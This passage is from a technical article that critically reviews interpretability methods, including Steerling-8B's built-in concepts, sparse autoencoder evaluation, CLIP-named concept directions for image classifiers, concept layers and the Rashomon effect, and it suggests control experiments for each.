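The third variant is less random than it sounds, because the restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, in one of the models Korznikov and colleagues used, hidden states have 2,304 numbers, and two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even so, they make a good case that these tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

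Guide Labs hasn't put Steerling-8B through the same test, so the autoencoder results don't show that built-in concepts are better. The company could train a small model with random, fixed concept embeddings and repeat its measurements. The concept loss would probably be just as good. If concept contribution and steering were also nearly as good, those measures would be as uninformative for Steerling-8B as the standard tests are for autoencoders.

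### Naming concepts in an unchanged model

One way to get named concepts without retraining is to fix the names first and then look for matching directions in the finished model. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, do this for image classifiers. For each class of image, a language model lists 25 visual features, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture fits a phrase, scores each feature at many places in each picture. The method then looks for directions in the classifier that satisfy

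A ≈ S × W

*A* holds the classifier's internal values at each location, *S* holds the scores from CLIP, and *W* holds one direction for each feature. Ordinary matrix factorisation learns both *S* and *W*, and someone has to name the results afterwards. This method keeps *S* fixed and learns only *W*, so each direction has a name from the start. For a new picture, the method keeps *W* fixed and works out how strongly each feature must be present to reproduce the classifier's values.

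Two tests measure whether the features matter. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important features are added, and deletion measures how much it suffers as they are removed. Higher is better for both. The table gives results for 500 classes of everyday images:

| Method | Names its concepts | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores from CLIP | Yes | 0.973 | 0.902 |
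| The same data with learned scores | No | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | No | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | No | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | No | 0.907 | 0.545 |

The drop from 0.902 to 0.507 leads Akash and colleagues to conclude that language helps the method find directions that matter to the classifier. That is plausible, but the scores in the comparison are neither based on language nor fixed, and either change could have contributed to the drop. Testing fixed scores for irrelevant phrases, such as "tuning pegs" for cats, would separate the two effects.

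The classifier also makes the same prediction from the rebuilt values as from the originals in almost every case, without using a remainder. This is less impressive because the method learns a separate set of directions for each class. The classifier is likely to predict "cat" from almost any mixture of directions learned from pictures of cats.

The method is fast, taking about 15 seconds per class to generate the features and a fraction of a second to fit the directions. It also explains the classifier that people use. However, Akash and colleagues tested it only on images, with at most 100 features per class, and a language model would need features for every kind of text. The method also leaves the earlier layers as opaque as Steerling-8B's module does.

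### Concepts deeper in the network

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, insert concept layers between a network's inner layers. They compute a direction for each concept by running the concept's name or description through the network up to that point. The concept layer measures how strongly the hidden state points in each of these directions, then rebuilds the hidden state from those measurements alone, discarding everything else. A short round of training adapts the later layers to the loss of information.

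One study used 100 concepts in a six-layer network with hidden states of 384 numbers. Accuracy hardly changed. On news articles, it was 91.6% for the original network and 91.8% with one or two general-purpose concept layers. Across three datasets, the modified networks gave the same answer as the original in 93% to 99% of cases.

This design meets the stronger version of nativeness, because the later layers receive only what the concepts preserve. In the Eiffel Tower example, a layer halfway through the network might show "France", and someone could replace it with "Japan" before the later layers computed the currency. The layers on either side would still be opaque, but one intermediate result would be visible.

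The same design would be difficult to use with a library as large as Steerling-8B's. The concept layer here has 100 directions in a space of 384 dimensions, so it discards whatever the concepts can't represent. Steerling-8B's 33,732 directions could very probably represent any hidden state in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the layer would return its input unchanged. It would constrain the network only if it also limited how many concepts could be active at once. A test with 100 random directions would also be useful, since the later layers might adapt to those as well as they do to the concept directions.

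### Equally good models with different explanations

Guide Labs has another argument against explaining models after training. Many different networks can perform equally well on the same task, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Their explanations can differ, and the same feature may count for a decision in one model and against it in another. The company points out that advice based on one model's explanation may therefore not hold for another. A bank might tell a rejected applicant to reduce her debts, then switch to an equally accurate model for which that change makes no difference.

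If two models reach their decisions in different ways, accurate explanations of them should differ. Differing explanations are a more serious problem when the same computation allows several of them and nothing determines which one is right.

Guide Labs answers that its method fixes the list of concepts, the formula for contributions and the meaning of a missing word before training starts. Every run therefore produces explanations in the same terms. This makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't determine how much each concept contributes. In the earlier example with a reversed embedding, "investing" contributed 1.8 to a logit in one version and −1.8 in the other, although the list of concepts, the formula and the model's output were the same.

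The losses make such extreme cases unlikely because they train embeddings to favour suitable words. But models can still show smaller differences in how they divide credit among "investing", related concepts and the remainder. The meanings of the discovered concepts are not fixed at all, so slot 5,000 might represent British spelling in one run and line breaks in another. Guide Labs criticises sparse autoencoders for the same instability.

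Comparing two small models that differ only in their random starting values would show how much the fixed list of concepts determines. If "investing" makes similar contributions to the same words in both models, the training method determines how concepts contribute to words as well as which concepts the explanation can name.
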